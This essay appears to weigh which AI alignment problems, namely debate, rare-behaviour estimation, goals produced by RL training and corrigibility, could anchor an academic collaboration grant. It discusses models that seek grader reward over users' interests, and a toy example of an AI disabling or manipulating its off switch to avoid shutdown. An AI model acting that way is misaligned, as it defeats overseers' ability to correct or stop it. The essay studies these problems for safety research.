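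There are probably enough professors working on debate. The complexity theorists Ilan Newman and Mario Szegedy joined Irving and others on a debate paper in February 2026. Two more papers followed that autumn. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* was written with the Australian AI Safety Institute, and *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* had Canadian public funding. Proving theorems doesn't require access to secret models. Experiments do need models, but ordinary ones have so far been enough to show that debate helps some weaker AI judges check the work of stronger AIs.

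### Estimating rare behaviour from a network's internals

A model that does something catastrophic once in a billion requests will pass any ordinary test, yet it may fail regularly once enough people use it. Let M be the model, D the distribution of requests it will receive, and C a test that equals 1 if an answer is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The problem is to estimate

p = Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], for x drawn from D

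when p is too small to measure by trying requests. If n random requests produce no catastrophe, a tester can be 95% confident only that p is below about 3/n. To show that p is below one in a billion takes three billion requests, and somebody has to check every answer.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano founded, wants to estimate p from the network's weights. A proof would be ideal but is probably out of reach for a large network, so ARC looks for what it calls heuristic arguments. In these, a researcher assumes that parts of the network are independent unless there is a known reason to think otherwise. Suppose a catastrophe requires ten internal signals to be high at once, and each is high for a tenth of requests. Then p is 10⁻¹⁰ if the signals are independent, but 1/10 if all ten respond to the same word. A good estimate depends on noticing such connections,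 and ARC wants arguments in a form that lets a computer check that the estimate follows from the connections found.

Eric Neyman of ARC stated a related conjecture in 2025. In a random reversible circuit that scrambles strings of 3n bits, about 2ⁿ of the inputs that end in n zeros should produce outputs that also end in n zeros. It would be an outrageous coincidence for a random circuit to have no such input. Neyman conjectures that for every circuit with no such input, there is a short explanation of why, which a fast program can check. The same program would reject every proposed explanation for at least 99% of random circuits. A proof of the conjecture would still leave the harder job of finding the explanations.

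This conjecture is the closest thing to a recent opening, though a modest one. The practical results are also early. In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared methods on small language models, including one that searched for requests that lead to the rare output and another that extrapolated from the network's internal signals. Both did better than plain sampling, but the search did better than the extrapolation, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to avoid having to find examples.

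The problem better meets the grant's condition of measurable goals. On a small network, researchers can run billions of requests to find the true p, then compare every method's estimate with it, giving each method the same amount of compute. The Many Electron Problem collaboration worked this way. UK AISI would welcome even an algorithm far too slow to run, if it was theoretically interesting.

Most of the people who know the problem well are at ARC and could not hold a share of a Simons grant. Probability theorists, statistical physicists and complexity theorists have the right skills, but someone would first have to interest them in the question. This may favour a collaboration, since It from Qubit drew in researchers in a similar way. Access to models is a small obstacle at first because companies publish the weights of many capable ones. Reflection's Beam, from November 2026, has 501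 billion weights, more than this kind of theory can handle for years.

### Predicting which goals training produces

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, and several different goals can earn the same reward. A model whose goal is to help its users and one whose goal is only a high score from its grader may behave identically until their outputs are no longer graded. The problem is to predict, from the starting model, the training tasks and the reward, which traits training will make more common. Predicting how the model will behave in situations unlike its training is harder and matters more for safety. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* lists several reasons a model that does well in training can still act unsafely elsewhere, including a change in the kind of requests it gets and a badly specified reward.

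Teun van der Weij and six co-authors announced a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 3, 2026). The framework measures the pressures in training that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can compare arguments they previously made only in words. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward. In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, enough variety in the tasks can likewise make reward-seeking dominant, even if it is very unlikely at first.

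Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a simple equation of this type, borrowed from population genetics. Let π be the share of answers that show some trait, and g the advantage in reward that the trait gives. Let L be the log-odds of the trait, ln(π/(1 − π)). Then

dL/dt ≈ 2κη g π(1 − π)

where κη is a constant of the training method. A trait with positive g spreads, one with negative g dies out, and one with no effect on reward stays at its original frequency. Because of the factor π(1 − π), the log-odds of a trait present in half of all answers change about 25 times faster than those of a trait present in 1%.

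The Reflection team fitted the constant on one training run and measured everything else before training began. Across 318 runs, a version of the equation for reward predicted how much each part of the reward would rise, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the results. The correlation was 0.46 for a simpler method based on the best score the model could already reach in several tries. The equation for traits correctly predicted whether certain bad habits would grow or shrink under different rewards, and the team used it to remove those habits.

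These habits, such as unnecessary formatting, are easy to see in an answer, but a goal is much harder to measure. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports an attempt by Apollo Research and OpenAI to do so, using four versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and some other authority, such as its users, wanted another, then observed which it sided with. Later versions sided more with the grader.

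The result may not generalize. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the test on Olmo 3 and found no such effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform to produce it, or the test may work differently on different models. One person was able to run the test during a training course because Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers publish versions from before and after this stage of training.

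The advances that opened up this problem are the most recent of all: a measurement in July, an equation tested on hundreds of runs in November, and a general framework in December. An initial project could be to predict the frequency of ten named traits before a training run and compare the forecasts with the outcome. A group would be wise to start with visible traits and leave goals for later, but it could easily spend seven years on the visible ones.

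The difficulties are staffing and access to models. Of the framework's seven authors, four are at Apollo Research and the others are at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and none lists a university affiliation. Ganguli's physicists, and biologists who study natural selection, could contribute the mathematics. But the versions of o3 are OpenAI's private property, so professors would have to use open models or rely on a company to grant them access.

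### What it means to accept correction

Some alignment problems are not yet mathematical enough to have an agreed answer, even in principle. One is how to design a corrigible AI. Unlike an ordinary agent that maximises a score, a corrigible AI would let people switch it off or change its goals, and wouldn't try to manipulate their decision.

Suppose an AI gets 10 points for finishing a task and none if somebody switches it off, and there is a 20% chance that somebody will. If it leaves the switch alone, it gets 8 points on average. If it disables the switch, it loses 1 point but is guaranteed the other 9, so it disables the switch. The designers could also give it 10 points for being switched off. It then has no reason to interfere, but it also has no reason to give up even a tenth of a point to repair a broken switch. If the designers set the reward for being switched off slightly too high,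 at 12, the AI will try to get itself switched off. Nate Soares and three colleagues described this difficulty in 2015.

In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that agents meeting some natural-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the use of their off switch. His theorems resemble the impossibility results that helped to start the fairness collaboration. In 2025 Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University proposed a solution in which the agent strictly ranks five aims, with deferring to people and keeping the switch available near the top and the task last. He proved that such an agent stays corrigible in certain settings where it has only partial information.

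It is debatable whether this definition captures what people want, and proving a theorem about it would not settle the question. Correcting an AI involves more than having a switch. An AI could leave the switch alone but tell people only things that will keep them from using it. Nobody has settled, also, what an AI should do when two people with equal authority give it opposite orders.

The foundation has allowed conceptual questions, at least in its older calls, and it funded work on fairness before that word had an agreed meaning. A proposal on correction would need one or two definitions that already rule out obvious cheating, similar to those the fairness group had. Its early goals could be to agree on a list of test cases, including the broken switch and the manipulated user, and to prove which definitions handle which cases. Few researchers could do this, and they are spread across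 philosophy, economics and computer science. A collaboration with twelve of them would include a large part of the field, so a referee could reasonably ask whether enough researchers remained outside it to challenge its work.

### How the four problems compare

| Problem | Recent opening | Early measurable goal | Eligible professors | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Strong: a new protocol and a proof of its limits (October 2026) | Yes: theorems from a published list | Probably enough, in complexity theory | Not needed for theorems |
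| Rare behaviour | Modest: Neyman's conjecture (2025) | Yes: beat sampling on small networks | Many with the right skills, few working on it | Open models are enough at first |
| Goals from training | Strong: several results from July to December 2026 | Yes for visible traits, unclear for goals | Few so far; the main authors work outside universities | Needs versions saved during training |
| Accepting correction | Weak: theorems and one proposed definition (2024–2025) | Partly: definitions tried on agreed cases | Few, in several fields | Not needed at first |

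Debate fits the foundation's criteria best. It has famous precedents in complexity theory, a new result that points to the next question, and people who could lead a group. A collaboration on rare behaviour would take more work to assemble but might gain more from the format, because it needs researchers from several fields who do not yet discuss this problem with one another.

A collaboration on the problem of goals would be hard to run from universities alone, although this is perhaps the problem that companies most need someone independent to study. A full collaboration on correction looks premature, but a smaller group might produce the definition it needs in two or three years.

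### A grant that ends in 2034

Academic grants are slow, which matters more for AI than for quantum gravity. The table gives the dates for a group applying in October 2026, assuming the foundation decides and starts paying on the same days of the year as in the previous round, whose dates UC Santa Cruz listed.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Letter of intent | October 29, 2026 |
| Decision | about July 1, 2027 |
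| Funding starts | about September 1, 2027 |
| Renewal review | 2031 |
| Latest possible end | August 2034 |

A July decision leaves little time to hire anyone by September. The foundation asks applicants to allow for this in their first-year budgets, according to the University of Guelph's *Simons Collaboration in Mathematics and the Physical Sciences*. Many of the postdocs, who do much of the work, might not arrive until autumn 2028. A group that missed the October deadline would presumably have to wait for the next round and would finish in 2035.

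The history of debate shows how quickly a research proposal can become outdated. The 2025 protocol appeared in June. If a group had applied that October for a grant to improve it, the money would have arrived in September 2026, and Li and colleagues published their better protocol a month later. The group would still have had plenty to do, but it would have needed a new plan almost immediately.

Forecasts of AI progress are not much help with planning, because the predicted dates shift by more than the length of the grant. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, AI researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. A year later, the date was 2047. AI has since progressed in mathematics much faster than either date would suggest.

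The grant's value depends partly on when AI can do most of a theorist's work. If that happens by the end of 2028, the group will have had funding for 16 of its 84 months. If it happens at the end of 2030, the group will have had 40 months of funding, and the foundation will not yet have held its first formal review. The director can change the group's direction before that review, but has little reason to return the money.

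One reply is to make the grants shorter. The Alignment Project planned to choose projects in ten weeks and fund them for a year or two. The Simons Foundation offers Targeted Grants in MPS, which have no deadline and, according to World Wide, no recommended amount. Four theorists could apply for two years of funding to work on debate. They would lose some of the benefit of a large collaboration, and good postdocs may prefer a longer contract elsewhere, but the plan would have less time to become obsolete.

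Another reply is that theorists can use the same AI systems that threaten to overtake them. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* came from researchers who had free access to OpenAI's models through a programme for academics. With such help, a group might do seven years of planned work in two, then move on to questions that had seemed too ambitious for its proposal. This reply is strong for debate, where a computer can check the proofs, but weaker for correction, where the hard part is agreeing on what to prove. Relying on an AI to decide what would make AI trustworthy is also uncomfortable, even if the AI is very good at mathematics.

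Some theory will remain relevant as AI training methods change. The lower bound that Li and colleagues proved applies to any pair of debaters, however intelligent, as long as the judge is a black box. People who want to check AI systems smarter than themselves in 2034 will still face that limit. The equation in the Beam report is likely to become outdated sooner, because it describes one family of training methods and companies change their methods often. For an applicant worried about the grant's timescale, limits and definitions are therefore better choices than formulas that describe current practice.

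This research won't help if a dangerous system arrives in 2029 and the useful theorem arrives in 2033. A funder who is confident that this will happen would do better to spend the money on faster work, but one who is unsure can reasonably fund both, because slow theory is valuable mainly if there is time to use it.

### Researchers the grant cannot pay

The foundation requires principal investigators to have faculty posts or the equivalent, which excludes many of the people who posed these problems. Irving is chief scientist at UK AISI, according to DIGIT. Jonah Brown-Cohen, who co-wrote all three main debate protocols since 2024, works at Google DeepMind. Neyman and Hilton did their work at a non-profit.

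Some of them could take part without receiving grant money. The foundation already allows this for scientists from national laboratories, and Ganguli's group includes Jared Kaplan of Anthropic as an affiliate. This works for people paid by a large company but is much less useful to an independent researcher who would have to work unpaid.

A second funder could pay those researchers directly. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* is a small example. Canadian public money supported the work, while ARIA and Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder in San Francisco, supported one of the researchers, Vinayak Pathak. In a Simons group, the foundation could pay the professors and another funder could pay two or three colleagues at non-profits. Both funders would have to decide at about the same time, which is difficult when one takes ten weeks and the other eight months.

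Universities could also hire these people. The rules on faculty posts apply to investigators, not to the postdocs they employ, so a professor could offer someone from a non-profit a three-year research job. Many would refuse because they left universities on purpose or earn more where they are. But it could be a good offer for a young researcher at a non-profit with uncertain funding.

The foundation doesn't own the models, so the group would have to get access to them another way. A company could let the group study saved versions of a model from one training run, perhaps an old one with little commercial value left. The group should insist on the right to publish without the company's approval, or its results would be of little use to outsiders. If no company agreed, the group could use Olmo 3 and other models with published training histories, or spend part of its budget training small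 models.

A collaboration would have one advantage here over the Alignment Project, which gets about a fifth of its money from OpenAI and lets each funder score applications by its own criteria. There is no sign that companies have misused this, but a group studying whether a company's training produces dangerous goals would be more convincing if that company paid none of the group's salaries.
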